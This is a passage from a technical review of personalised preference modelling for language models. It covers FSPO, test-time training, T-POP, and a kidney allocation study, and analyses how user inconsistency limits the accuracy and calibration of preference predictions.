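The contrast with *Spectral Souping* (2026) is greater. That method learns from a user's feedback how to combine models that each specialise in one attribute, and Shen and colleagues adapted its estimator to their library. It allows negative weights, so it can subtract a model whose style the user dislikes. With 10 comparisons of summaries, its fits were 1.83 apart on average, compared with 0.07 for BPM. The personas still preferred its outputs in 68% of decided judgments.

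Averaging over the posterior is probably part of BPM's problem. After a few answers, many different weightings remain plausible, and their average is close to equal weights. This average minimises the expected squared error in the weights, but it doesn't necessarily produce the best model. On summaries, the single most probable weighting under the same priors, computed on a transformed scale, beat the posterior mean in 71% of decided judgments, but on captions it won only 42%.

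A final experiment mixed the maximum-likelihood weights with equal weights, in the proportion that gave the best NLL on held-out choices. Against BPM, this mixture won 70% of decided judgments on summaries, 42% on captions and 45% on stories. Maximum likelihood alone won a larger share on all three tasks, even though the mixture was chosen to predict choices better. It may therefore be a mistake to use the same weights for predicting choices and for merging. A developer could keep the posterior for prediction and tune the merge proportions separately, by asking users which outputs they prefer.

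## Few-shot preference optimisation: reading a user's comparisons from the prompt

A language model can also take a user's comparisons as ordinary text in its prompt, with no separate weights or encoder for the user. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) train a model to work this way, and real people preferred its answers to those of unpersonalised models about 70% of the time. It is less clear whether such models use the user's choices or only the text around them. None of the works in this section measures calibration, so we have to infer most of what we can say about the models' probabilities from their training.

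### Training over many users

Each training step in few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) picks a user, puts a few of that user's comparisons into the prompt, and tests the model on another comparison by the same user. As in Meta Reward Modeling, training reduces the average error on these other comparisons. The model needs no retraining for a new user, because that user's comparisons go into the prompt.

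FSPO has no separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more probable training has made it. Write D for the user's comparisons and x for the new prompt. The lead of response a over response b is

h = ln [π(a | x, D) / π_ref(a | x, D)] − ln [π(b | x, D) / π_ref(b | x, D)]

where π is the probability that the model gives to a response and π_ref is the probability from a frozen earlier copy of it. If the user chose a, the main version of FSPO minimises

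(h − 1/(2β))²

This loss is called IPO, and the setting β determines how large a lead the chosen response should get.

The squared loss changes how to turn the lead into a probability. Suppose users with the same reference comparisons choose a with probability p. The average loss is then lowest at h = (2p − 1)/(2β), which gives

p = ½ + βh

A well-fitted model therefore contains a probability, but the usual logistic formula doesn't recover it. When p is 70%, βh is 0.2, and σ(0.2) is only 55%. Even for a choice that every such user would make, σ(βh) is only 62%. Singh and colleagues also trained a version with DPO (direct preference optimisation), a loss for which σ(βh) is the right formula. They used both versions to generate responses and didn't report a probability from either.

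Optionally, the model first writes a description of the user based on the comparisons, then uses both the comparisons and the description to respond to the new prompt. Training rewards descriptions that are close in meaning to the simulated user's true description.

Generating a description of the user can lead to a guess being treated as fact in the final answer. In one published example, the true user is a 53-year-old travel blogger who values spontaneity and financial security. The generated description says that she may value environmental sustainability, which the true description doesn't mention. The final answer recommends volunteer work because of her "affinity for" sustainability, with no "may". Writing several descriptions and averaging the predictions over them would preserve some of this uncertainty, but it would take more computation.

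### Users built to be consistent

All of FSPO's main training data is synthetic, with more than a million comparisons across three tasks. Two tasks are fairly narrow, asking for reviews in a given tone and length and explanations for a given level of education. The third, Roleplay, covers general questions such as what to do at the weekend, and has 1,500 simulated users. Each user starts as an age, a gender and a region, which a language model expands into a short description. To produce responses that users will disagree about, a model lists several viewpoints on a question and then writes an answer from each.

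A short description of a simulated user leaves many choices open. If it doesn't mention diet, the user may favour a vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. Singh and colleagues remove such contradictions. When the description doesn't settle a comparison, GPT-4o picks a response at random and adds a detail to the description that would explain the choice. GPT-4o then relabels the comparisons from the finished description, seeing each pair in both orders, and Singh and colleagues drop the pairs where its choice depends on the order.

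Refining the descriptions reduced the average entropy of a simulated user's answer from 0.64 to 0.13 nats (a coin toss has 0.69). On a single comparison with these entropies, the user would give the same answer 66% of the time before refinement and 97% after.

Singh and colleagues consider this consistency crucial for transfer to real users. It probably helps the model learn what a choice implies about a person, but it is a drawback for calibration because training on users who almost never contradict themselves favours near-certain predictions. Like VPL, FSPO is trained on few contradictory histories, even though many people would choose both the vegan cake and the steakhouse.

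Inconsistency also reduces how much a few answers can reveal about a user. Singh and colleagues point out that N comparisons can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, or 256 for eight comparisons. If users reverse one answer in ten at random, eight answers carry at most 4.2 bits of information, enough to distinguish about 19 kinds.

### Results on simulated and real users

On Roleplay, GPT-4o judged whether a simulated user would prefer each method's response to one from the original model, Llama 3.2 3B. FSPO was tested on users and questions that were not in its training data.

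| Method | Reference comparisons | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, comparisons added to the prompt | 8 | 63.2% |
| VPL | not stated | 67.3% |
| IPO without personalisation | 0 | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 1 | 65.7% |
| FSPO | 4 | 72.1% |
| FSPO | 8 | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a generated description | 8 | 90.3% |
| Original model given the true description | 0 | 90.9% |

Ordinary preference training on the same data, with no information about the user, has a win rate of 72.4%. Eight comparisons therefore add about ten percentage points, and four or fewer add nothing. This suggests that FSPO needs more comparisons than the headline figure implies, at least without the description step.

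Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person made nine comparisons, which went into the prompt, and then chose between an FSPO response and a baseline response on eleven new questions. Participants chose the FSPO response 68.2% of the time when the baseline was the original model, and 72.3% when it was a model fine-tuned to imitate responses from the same synthetic data. The compared responses were similar in length, used plain paragraphs and made the same number of suggestions, so formatting is unlikely to explain the result.

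The study doesn't include the unpersonalised IPO model, which would have been the most useful baseline. On simulated users, that model beat the original model by about as much as FSPO did on real people, so we can't tell how much of the 68% comes from personalisation and how much from generally better answers. The reported significance test also treats the choices as independent, although each participant made eleven of them.

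FSPO could also have done well by picking up information about participants from the questions, without using their nine choices. Singh and colleagues selected the questions using each participant's age group, gender and continent. Roleplay includes questions specific to these traits, such as an elderly person asking about retirement. If participants saw questions like these, the questions alone would have revealed something about them, whichever responses they picked. Running the model again with the nine choices reversed would show how much the choices mattered.

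The same data would allow a rough calibration check. Predicting each of a participant's nine comparisons from the other eight would give 450 predictions of real choices across all participants. The check would miss some kinds of error, because no participant answered the same comparison twice or came back on another day.

On PRISM, a version of FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 61.7% for unpersonalised IPO. This is surprisingly high, since the personalised methods in the earlier sections reached 59% to 71% on that dataset. The one-paragraph description of the test doesn't give the number of reference comparisons or explain how they were separated from the targets. PRISM participants rated several responses to the same message. If one of those responses appears in both a reference comparison and a target comparison, the model can reuse the user's earlier judgement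 of it without learning anything general about the user. It is unclear whether this happened, but the figure needs to be replicated before we rely on it.

### Reversing the labels

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether reward models use the user's choices in their prompts. They trained two small language models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, to score responses given four of a user's comparisons in the prompt. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some or all of those comparisons without changing the text of the prompts or responses.

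A changed label doesn't always justify a changed prediction. A user who reverses an answer about honesty may still prefer the same response when the next comparison turns on something else. The users were all simulated, from PersonalLLM and the two UltraFeedback datasets used to test VPL, so Wang and colleagues could work out what each reversal implied. They first checked that the original history settled the target comparison. After changing the labels, they listed all the simulated users who would have given the new answers. They kept the reversal only if at least one such user existed and every one of them preferred the other target response. (The swapped-user test on VPL reverses every answer and has no such check.)

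The flip rate is the share of these reversals that changed the model's prediction, counted only where the original prediction was right. It averaged 14%, so the models usually kept their original answer even though every user consistent with the new labels would have chosen the other response.

The models made some use of the comparisons. On the two-user dataset, UF-P-2, the smaller model reached 97% accuracy on its training data with the comparisons in the prompt and 48% without them, but its accuracy on new data was only 53%. The model had probably memorised its training examples. Each example had four comparisons drawn from a pool of 100, which allows almost four million combinations, so the set of texts nearly always identified the example. The model could learn which response went with which set without learning what the labels meant. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the models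 rely on shortcuts, such as the questions a user asked earlier.

Adding an explicit instruction to pay attention to the labels, in both training and test prompts, didn't solve the problem. The flip rate rose from 7% to 9% on UF-P-2 but fell from 21% to 8% on the four-user version.

These results justify running the same test on FSPO, but they don't show that FSPO would fail it. FSPO is a larger model, trained on far more comparisons and many more users. A model with 53% accuracy has barely learned the task, and many of its correct predictions are lucky guesses that we wouldn't expect to change with the labels.

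The test also excludes inconsistent users by design. If the two users in UF-P-2 disagree on every pair, reversing only two of the four labels produces a history that neither could have given, so the test discards the reversal. As with VPL, such half-reversed histories would be more informative about calibration, but a flip rate couldn't measure whether a model responds to them correctly. If a change in the labels lowers the model's probability for a response from 90% to 60%, its prediction hasn't flipped, even though the probability may have moved by the right amount.

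### Writing the choices into the model

Wang and colleagues propose test-time training, in which each comparison changes some of the model's parameters before it scores a new response. The parameters belong to a few existing layers and start from the same values for every user. For each comparison, the update is

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here W is a weight matrix in one of the model's layers, and k⁺ and k⁻ are that layer's activations at the end of the chosen and rejected responses. The vector v is a learned direction linked to higher scores, and η is the step size. After the update, a new response scores higher if its activations resemble those of responses the user chose, and lower if they resemble those of responses the user rejected. The update takes one pass through the model and avoids the slower calculations of ordinary training.

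The average flip rate rose to 78%, and accuracy improved too. The table gives accuracy for the smaller model.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Bradley–Terry | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Comparisons in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Test-time training | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

In a simplified model with one such layer, Wang and colleagues prove that reversing every label flips the sign of the change that the comparisons make to the score difference, but not its size. The prediction may not flip, because the shared model's own preference remains. Suppose the shared model puts response a ahead by 1 point and the user's comparisons add 2. Response a then leads by 3 points, which gives it a 95% probability of being preferred. With the labels reversed, it trails by 1 point and the probability is 27%.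 If the comparisons had added only 0.5, reversing the labels would have lowered the probability from 82% to 62%, and the model would still have predicted response a.

The same formula suggests that if someone answers a comparison one way and later the other way, the two updates cancel and the prediction returns to the shared model's. The method would then treat a user who contradicts every earlier answer like one who has given no answers. Predictions for the inconsistent user should be closer to 50% than the shared model's, because the contradictions show that this user is hard to predict.

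Answers that agree cause the opposite problem, overconfidence, because each update is the same size however well the model already predicts the user's choices. If four similar answers each add 0.5 points to a lead that starts at zero, the prediction is 88%. Forty such answers would add 20 points and bring it to practically 100%, even for a user who makes that choice only 88% of the time. Training always used four comparisons, so it couldn't correct for this. The order of the answers also doesn't affect the sum, so an old preference counts as much as a new one. Wang and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work.

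### From simulated to real users

Results are less encouraging in tests closer to real users, though two recent tests are easy to misread. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that met these wishes and one that avoided them. In the main test, no reward model picked the right response more than 76% of the time in any of the three subject areas, whereas Gemini-3-Flash scored 98% to 99% when given the list.

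However, the main test gives the models no information about the user, so the 76% measures how often a general reward model favours the response that suits the user, not how well the models personalise. Human annotators rated the preferred responses somewhat higher for general helpfulness, at about 4.9 out of 5 compared with 4.3 to 4.6. A simple classifier based only on how often each response used common words such as "the" and "of" reached 61% to 65%.

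Adding the user's earlier questions to the prompt lowered the general reward models' accuracy on average. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a separate model first used those questions to infer what the user wanted. Including the user's history helped personalised models built on Llama-3.1-8B in 12 of 15 cases. The benchmark has no reference comparisons, and its preferred responses are determined by how they were written rather than by a user's choice. It therefore can't test how a model handles a user's inconsistency.

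*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used real chatbot conversations from 50 people. Language models inferred facts about each person, selected those relevant to a new prompt, and used them in a response. Three paid annotators checked each stage. Of the 1,225 inferred facts that annotators doubted or rejected, 54% were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from a single translation request that someone is learning French. FSPO's description step carries a similar risk. FSPO was also trained on simulated users with tidy, complete descriptions, which may not prepare it for people who reveal much less.

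The models also applied too much of what they had inferred. Each annotator judged about 20% of the facts relevant to a given prompt, while the language models selected 40% to 60%. Agreement was highest among the models, lower among the annotators, and lowest between the models and the annotators. Using several language models to play or judge users is therefore a weak safeguard, because they may all make the same mistake.

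In the last stage, the annotators rated 55% of the personalised responses as no better than a generic one. Differences between the tests could explain the apparent conflict with FSPO's win rate of about 70%. FSPO's participants judged answers meant for themselves, to questions where personal taste obviously matters, whereas Zhang and colleagues' annotators judged on behalf of strangers, and the prompts came from a general collection of instructions.

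Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict the annotators' ratings, but these reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3. Better predictions were probably possible, even though the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at just 0.325. Averaging the ratings of three people who agree to this extent removes some of their individual variation, and by a standard formula, an ideal predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.77 with that average. The study doesn't measure how inconsistent each person is, which is different from how much annotators disagree with one another.

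Of the language models that Zhang and colleagues used as judges, Llama-3.3-70B had the highest rank correlation with the annotators, at 0.38, but it also inflated its ratings the most. On a five-point scale where 3 means no preference, it gave personalised responses an average of 4.0, while the annotators gave them 3.2. Rank correlation doesn't depend on whether ratings are too high overall, so a preference model trained on this judge's choices could rank responses fairly well and still greatly overstate the probability that a person will prefer the personalised one.

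## The kidney allocation study: people who answer the same question differently

Most of the users in the previous sections were simulated, and they rarely contradicted themselves. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports how often real people do. In the study, 404 people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and they saw some of the same pairs again over several days. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average. No model could have predicted all of these answers, so a calibrated one has to give some probability to the less usual answer. It is much harder to establish whether the participants were answering randomly or changing their minds.

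### The repeated cases

Each comparison described two hypothetical patients by eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of child dependents and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Keswani and colleagues analysed 404 of the 1,410 participants, those with at least three valid sessions. These people may well be more patient, and so more consistent, than ordinary users.

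Six cases appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a random order each time so that participants would not recognise the repeats. In two cases, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. Participants answered the first two cases more consistently than the other four.

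Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated case that match their more frequent answer. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable. The 6% to 20% is the average shortfall from 100% stability, so two answers to the same case differ more often than that. If a person departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time, two of their answers will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time.

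The measure also overstates the stability of the least consistent people, because it counts whichever answer they gave more often as their usual one. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would appear, on average, 66% stable after six answers and 62% stable after ten.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, earlier ran two smaller studies of this kind, with 19 and 52 people and up to ten sessions each. In the larger study, participants' choices on one case split almost evenly, with 53% going to one of the patients, but individuals gave their own usual answer 86% of the time on average. Personalisation could therefore improve predictions a lot on this case, although people still departed from their usual answer 14% of the time.

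### Close calls

To measure how difficult each case was for each person, Keswani and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the person's other answers and took the gap between the two patients' scores. A smaller gap meant a harder case. Response stability was lower on harder cases, for people whose choices depended on more features, and where people took longer to answer. They conclude that the instability is connected with how people deliberate and isn't just random noise.

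Random choice around a stable preference would also make people contradict themselves more often on harder questions, so this pattern doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed. Under the formula σ(w·Δφ/τ), a person with fixed weights and a fixed temperature is less consistent when the options are close. In the earlier example with τ at 0.2, shrinking the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the favoured option's probability from 88% to 62%.

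Part of the link may also come from how difficulty is measured. An erratic person gets small fitted weights, which bring the patients' scores close together and make every case count as hard for that person. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. They still found a rank correlation of 0.54 between the score gap and response stability on the controversial cases, so the relationship looks real.

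In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual one than over answers that matched it (on one case, an average of 13.7 seconds versus 9.1), so haste doesn't explain most of the instability. This weakens the case for methods that treat inconsistency as a sign of a careless annotator. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), for example, proposes having annotators label the same item twice, on the assumption that a fully committed annotator will be consistent over time. On a close call, someone who thinks hard about both answers could fail this check.

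### Did people's weights change?

For a second measure, model stability, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each person's 60 answers in each session. They then compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs of patients:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Model stability is 1 if the two models always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. If they agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, it is 0.6.

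Model stability fell as the time between sessions increased, with a rank correlation of −0.12. This weak trend is some evidence of real change, since purely random variation around fixed weights would produce no trend.

The level of model stability is harder to interpret because 60 answers don't determine eight weights exactly, so two fits will differ even if the person never changes. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by simulating participants who applied a fixed list of rules without error. Logistic models fitted to different sessions of the simulated participants agreed on about 90% of pairs, compared with 83% to 85% for the real ones. The simulated participants' models therefore disagreed more than half as often as the real participants' models, even though the simulated participants were perfectly consistent.

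Boerstler and colleagues interpret the remaining difference as evidence that people's way of deciding changed between sessions. Comparing them with a participant who never answers randomly doesn't justify that conclusion. Someone with fixed weights who answers a little randomly gives noisier data, so that person's session models would also agree on less than 90% of pairs. Simulating participants with fixed weights and a realistic amount of randomness would show how much disagreement, if any, remains to be explained by changing weights.

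The 2025 study's design allows a more direct test. Each repeated case appeared twice in a session, and sessions lasted 22 minutes on average. When someone answers the same case differently within a session, the change is probably random. More disagreement between sessions than within them would therefore suggest either that preferences had changed or that people had remembered their first answer within the session. The response stability measure hides this difference because it pools repeats within and between sessions.

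### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues split the participants into four groups at the median of each measure. They describe how each group's session models changed and suggest a mechanism.

| Group | People | Change over the sessions | Suggested mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable model | 147 | Relied on fewer features | Growing use of the most important feature |
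| Stable answers, unstable model | 49 | Relied on fewer features, after starting with more | Growing use of the most important feature |
| Unstable answers, stable model | 55 | Kept relying on many features | Little change in preference, but complex decisions |
| Unstable answers, unstable model | 153 | Relied on many features, whose importance kept shifting | Deciding each case separately, or answering more randomly |

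The evidence about the last group is weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the shift in the features' importance, but they measure the shift as a running total of squared changes, which can only increase. Random answers would also make the fitted importances fluctuate and spread over many features, even if the person's weights stayed the same. Relying on many features may therefore be an effect of inconsistent answers rather than a cause.

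The grouping may also be flawed. The formula for a person's overall model stability adds up the values for each pair of consecutive sessions, so it has four terms for someone with five sessions and only two for someone with three. Unless Keswani and colleagues corrected for this, people who completed fewer sessions would tend to be classed as having an unstable model.

Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for the narrowing in the first two groups. Participants may have been mentally tired and looked only at the feature they cared about most, or they may have worked out what mattered to them as they made more choices. The choices could be identical in both cases, so Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone can't show why a preference changed, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

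This seems right, although the timing of choices can help a little. Tiredness should wear off during a two-day break. If a narrowing continues from one session to the next, it is more likely due to boredom, a learned shortcut or a considered view, but the choices can't show which of these it is.

Asking people what matters to them is not enough either. Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings differed most from the fitted importances among the people with the most stable answers, apparently because those people named more features than their choices reflected. They may have considered those features but rarely found them decisive, or they may have named what they thought ought to matter.

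### Prediction errors and the passage of time

Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network for each person on 80% of that person's answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula, and tested it on the rest. Each network had roughly 140 to 240 comparisons to train on, far more than a few-shot model would have. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. When they fine-tuned a single language model, GPT-2, on everybody's answers, the gap was only 5 points, but the error rate was higher for every group.

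At least some of the 16-point gap is unavoidable, since even a perfect model makes more errors on people who are harder to predict. A model is miscalibrated only if its probabilities don't reflect that difficulty. Keswani and colleagues report error rates but not the quality of the probabilities. Their data would suit a calibration check unusually well, though, because each participant made between 180 and 300 comparisons, compared with about nine target comparisons per PRISM user in the earlier tests.

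They also trained models on a single session and tested them on the later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, the error rate rose significantly with the number of comparisons since training in three of the four tests. In the fourth, which used the model trained on session 2, the rise fell just short of significance.

The rise in error was small compared with the differences between people. According to the regression in the study's appendix, the error of a model trained on session 1 rose for this group by about four percentage points between the 10th and the 240th later comparison. The gap between this group and the most stable one was already about ten points at the start.

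The model trained on session 4 could be tested only on session 5, and its error for the unstable group also rose by about four points within that one sitting. Drift over several days can't explain that rise, so tiredness or fading attention is more likely. The significance levels are probably too optimistic. The regression for this model uses 6,117 observations, each measuring error over a batch of ten consecutive comparisons, but 404 people with six separate batches each could supply only 2,424. The batches must therefore overlap, and ordinary regression treats them as independent.

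Over about a week, it seems more important for a model to detect that a person is inconsistent than to account for the age of their answers. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may change more over longer periods.

### Which preference should a model follow?

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in a person's preferences, such as those from reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones, such as those from fatigue. The system might then align with the person's latest preference, an earlier one, a combination of the two, or one the person has not yet formed.

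Which session the model should follow depends on what the model is for. Suppose a participant weighs five features in the first session but by the fifth looks only at the years of life gained. If the habit lasts, a calibrated forecast of the next choice has to follow the fifth session, whether the participant simplified out of boredom or conviction. A hospital that wants its policy to reflect the participant's considered judgement may have good reason to prefer the first session, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast can be a poor guide to what the hospital should do.

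If a developer removes the answers that a user gave when tired, the model will be overconfident whenever the user is tired again. It therefore seems better to fit the forecast to all the answers, ideally with the time and circumstances of each, and to decide separately which of them should influence the system's behaviour.

Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who picks different patients on different days may be indifferent between them, and that this indifference can be stable. A model then doesn't have to choose between conflicting preferences. If a chatbot user is indifferent between two responses, 50% is the right forecast and either response will do. Kidney patients do care which of them is chosen, so Boerstler and colleagues think that models for such decisions should represent indifference explicitly.

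*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to annotators whose answers are unreliable. One version checks first whether a person's answers are consistent over time, and then whether they survive a change in how the question is framed. This makes sense for a shared model, which can learn from other people instead. It does much less for a personal model. Multiplying the whole log-likelihood of one user's answers by 0.5 leaves the best-fitting weights for that user exactly where they were, unless there is also a penalty or prior. With a prior, the forecast moves towards the prior's prediction and not necessarily towards 50%, the same weakness that test-time training has when contradictory answers cancel out. (The next section covers methods designed for contradictory answers, and the one after it covers methods that give recent answers more weight.)

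### The same chatbot answers, three days later

Hypothetical decisions about kidney allocation are very different from choosing between two chatbot answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest that is closer to how a personal reward model would be used. Participants saw two responses to a query from their own ChatGPT history. A language model wrote both responses, one with access to facts about the participant and one without.

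Ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of them, or 68.0%. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The two groups had 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference could be chance, but it fits the kidney results on close decisions.

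We would also expect the 32% disagreement from someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time. In this small sample, people choosing between chatbot responses were about as inconsistent as the kidney participants were on their least stable case.

### A ceiling on accuracy

The retest implies a limit on how accurate any model can be. Suppose a user picks the first response in a comparison with probability p, that p is the same on both occasions, and that the two choices are independent. The user picks the first response twice with probability p² and the second response twice with probability (1 − p)². If every comparison has the same p, then

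p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

which gives p = 0.8 or p = 0.2. Even a model that knows p can do no better than predict the likelier response every time, and it will be right 80% of the time.

In reality p differs between comparisons, but this can only lower the ceiling. Write c for the larger of p and 1 − p, which is the best possible accuracy on that comparison. The expected agreement is then

½ + 2(c − ½)²

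For agreement to average 0.68, (c − ½)² must average 0.09. The average of a set of numbers can't exceed the square root of the average of their squares, so c − ½ averages at most 0.3, and c averages at most 0.8.

The ceiling may be much lower. Suppose users are certain about 36% of comparisons and answer the other 64% at random. They will still give the same answer twice 68% of the time (36% plus half of 64%), but the best possible accuracy is now only 68%. This is the lowest ceiling compatible with the retest, so the true one lies between 68% and 80%.

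The best possible Brier score doesn't have this ambiguity. Two choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and a model that states the true p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). The best score is therefore half the disagreement rate, or 0.16, however much p varies, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. Anyone who retests their own users could calculate this figure to see how much their model could still improve.

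The ceiling on a model's accuracy can be higher than the retest rate. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* introduces a model that predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly for people outside its training data, and describes this as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%. By the calculation above, the ceiling for those comparisons could be as high as 85%. In the quarter of comparisons where the model was most confident, it was right 88.8% of the time, so its confidence helps separate easy comparisons from hard ones, whether or not its probabilities are calibrated.

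Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, also use a retest as a benchmark. When 1,052 Americans retook a survey two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their answers, while the best simulation of them matched 75.2%. Under the same assumptions, the highest accuracy a simulation could reach is at least 79.5% and could be as high as 89%, the square root of the agreement rate. The simulation may therefore be further from that maximum than the benchmark suggests.

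### How firm is the 80%?

The calculation assumes that users had to pick one of the two responses, but participants in the chatbot retest could also answer "about the same". Participants initially preferred one response in all 75 comparisons, and a tie the second time seems to count as disagreement. Ties made up 18% of the judgments in the main dataset. If 13 of the 24 disagreements were ties, participants chose the same response in 51 (82%) of the 62 comparisons where they picked one both times, and the ceiling for such choices would be as high as 90%.

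Memory has the opposite effect. If participants remembered a fifth of their earlier answers and repeated them, the remaining answers would have agreed only 60% of the time, and the ceiling for predicting a fresh choice would be 72%.

The effect of a real change of preference depends on when the model last received information from the user. Suppose that one preference in ten reversed during the three days, so that p became 1 − p. The observed agreement of 68% would then imply that users pick their currently preferred response 84% of the time. A model with up-to-date information could reach 84% accuracy, while a model with information only about the old preferences would be right about 77% of the time.

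Finally, the sample is very small. If the 75 comparisons are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the agreement rate is about 57% to 78%, which puts the upper limit on accuracy between 68% and 87%. The real uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people. The pairs were also unusual, because a language model had selected them for large differences in their use of personal information. The upper limit may be higher or lower for other datasets, and each would need its own retest.

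## T-POP and EXACT: contradictory answers as noise and as context

When a user picks the short response on Monday and the long one on Tuesday, a model can treat one choice as noise, or it can look for a difference between the two questions that explains the change. T-POP and EXACT both adapt a language model to a user without retraining it. T-POP fits one reward to all the user's choices, so it treats contradictions as noise, while EXACT assumes that preferences differ by topic. Ten or so choices will often fit both explanations. Neither method has a way to decide between them, and neither paper measures calibration.

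### One round of T-POP

*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first appeared September 2025) starts with no data about the user and learns during ordinary use. It treats the task as a dueling bandit, a standard problem in which a learner repeatedly shows two options and sees which one wins. The learner has to balance showing good options against showing informative ones.

A small neural network holds the user's reward r, which it computes from a text's embedding. One round works as follows:

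1. The user asks a question, and the language model begins two answers to it.
2. At each position, T-POP takes the 40 most probable next tokens (words or pieces of words) for each answer and pools them.
3. The first answer gets the token with the highest π + ωr. Here π is the token's probability under the language model, r is the reward for the text so far with that token added, and ω sets the strength of the personalisation.
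4. The second answer gets the token that maximises the same sum plus a bonus for uncertainty.
5. The user picks one of the finished answers. T-POP adds the choice to the history and refits the network to the whole history, using the Bradley–Terry likelihood and a penalty on large parameters.

The bonus measures epistemic uncertainty and has the same form as the quantity that PReF uses to select questions. Qu and colleagues also tried a bonus for tokens where the language model's own uncertainty was high. After 20 rounds, answers scored 0.53 with that bonus and 0.64 with T-POP's.

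These scores come from ArmoRM, a general reward model that rates how well an answer fits the target style. GPT-4o simulated the users, each of whom preferred answers in one style, such as concise or uplifting. For the concise user, the score rose from 0.39 without personalisation to 0.56 after five choices and 0.63 after ten.

### Reversing answers early, midway and late

To imitate inconsistent people, Qu and colleagues reversed some of the concise user's 100 choices at random.

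| Choices reversed, out of 100 | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 |
| 6 | 0.656 |
| 17 | 0.651 |
| 37 | 0.649 |
| 49 | 0.610 |
| 68 | 0.553 |
| 89 | 0.493 |

The score hardly changes with up to 37 reversals. In the lower rows, the choices contain almost no information about what the user wants at 49 reversals, and at 89 they indicate that the user wants long answers. The score for concision should then fall below the 0.451 of an untrained reward network, but it stays above. Part of the improvement therefore seems to come from something other than the user's preferences, and it is unclear what.

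In a second test, Qu and colleagues reversed 21 choices within one third of the session. The score was 0.645 when the reversals came early, 0.643 when they came midway and 0.656 when they came late, the same as with no reversals. The researchers suggest that early reversals mislead the network before it has learned anything stable. They think midway reversals do slightly more harm because these contradict a direction the network has already learned and make it swing back and forth.

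The difference between early and midway is only 0.002, and Qu and colleagues give no error bars, so it may well be due to chance. T-POP also weights every choice in the history equally, so the order can matter only indirectly, through the pairs that T-POP generates and the state from which the network continues training.

The late result is more interesting, because 21 reversals in the last 33 choices look much like a user who began to prefer long answers around round 68. T-POP carried on writing concise ones. This is the right response to noise and the wrong one to a lasting change. (The next section covers methods that give recent answers more weight.)

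Real people would probably not reverse their choices at a constant rate either. As T-POP learns, both of its answers should suit the user better, which makes the choice between them harder. The kidney study found that people contradict themselves more often on close decisions, so users might become less consistent during a session.

### From a true preference to a recorded choice

The usual statistical treatment of noise separates the choice that a user would make without error from the one that the system records. Let p be the probability that the user would choose response a without error, and let ε be the flip rate, the probability that the choice then gets reversed. The system can record a choice of a in two ways. Either the user favours a and no flip occurs, with probability (1 − ε)p, or the user favours b and a flip occurs, with probability ε(1 − p). Adding the two gives

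P(recorded choice is a) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and ε = 0.2, this is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. If the user's next choice is subject to the same errors, a calibrated forecast of it is 77%. The 95% is the probability of the same choice if the user made no errors. A model trained to recover p will therefore look overconfident when tested on ordinary recorded choices.

A flip rate differs from the temperature τ, although both pull probabilities towards 50%. The table compares a flip rate of 20% with multiplying τ by 2.4; the two give the same result at p = 0.95.

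| Probability without error | With a 20% flip rate | With the higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 54% |
| 95% | 77% | 77% |
| 99.9% | 80% | 94% |

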